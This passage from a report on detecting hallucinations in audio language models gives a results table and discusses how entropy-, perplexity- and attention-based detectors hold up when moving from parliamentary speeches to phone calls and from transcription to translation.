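| Qwen-2-Audio | Token entropy | 49% / 67% | 47% / 58% |
| Qwen-2-Audio | Attention, all measurements | 58% / 61% | 57% / 51% |
| Voxtral-3B | Token entropy | 44% / 59% | 42% / 51% |
| Voxtral-3B | Attention, all measurements | 69% / 55% | 68% / 47% |
| Voxtral-3B | Attention, 99 measurements | 66% / 64% | 65% / 57% |

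After the correction, the attention detector for Qwen-2-Audio does worse on calls than on speeches, so it probably ranks utterances less accurately on calls, in addition to having a poorly fitting threshold. Resetting the threshold would remove many false alarms, but perplexity would still rank them better.

The correction removes only the advantage that a guessing detector would have, so the two collections are still not fully comparable. On the speeches, token entropy found half of Qwen-2-Audio's hallucinations with a precision of 50%, which means it wrongly flagged 1.7% of the other utterances. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision on the calls would be 88%, only because more utterances there contain hallucinations. The higher scores of entropy and perplexity on calls therefore don't prove the study's suggestion that they rank noisy conversations better than speeches.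 Comparisons between detectors on the same recordings don't have this problem.

Using fewer measurements helped the detector handle the shift from speeches to calls. For Voxtral-3B, the researchers kept 99 measurements that were useful in at least four of five divisions of the training data. This smaller detector did slightly worse than the full version on speeches but much better on calls, where it also beat token entropy. A detector with thousands of measurements can fit details of parliamentary speech that do not recur in conversation.

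Changing the task hurt detection more than changing the recordings did. When the researchers applied a detector trained on transcription to Qwen-2-Audio's speech translations, it flagged 90% of them, although only the worst 5% counted as hallucinations. Its AUPR was 15%, compared with 25% for token entropy. A detector of the same kind trained on translations reached 44%. The two tasks defined hallucinations differently, which may explain part of the failure. But the useful attention heads differed too. For each measurement, only 10% to 32% of the top 50 heads in Qwen-2-Audio were the same for transcription and translation.
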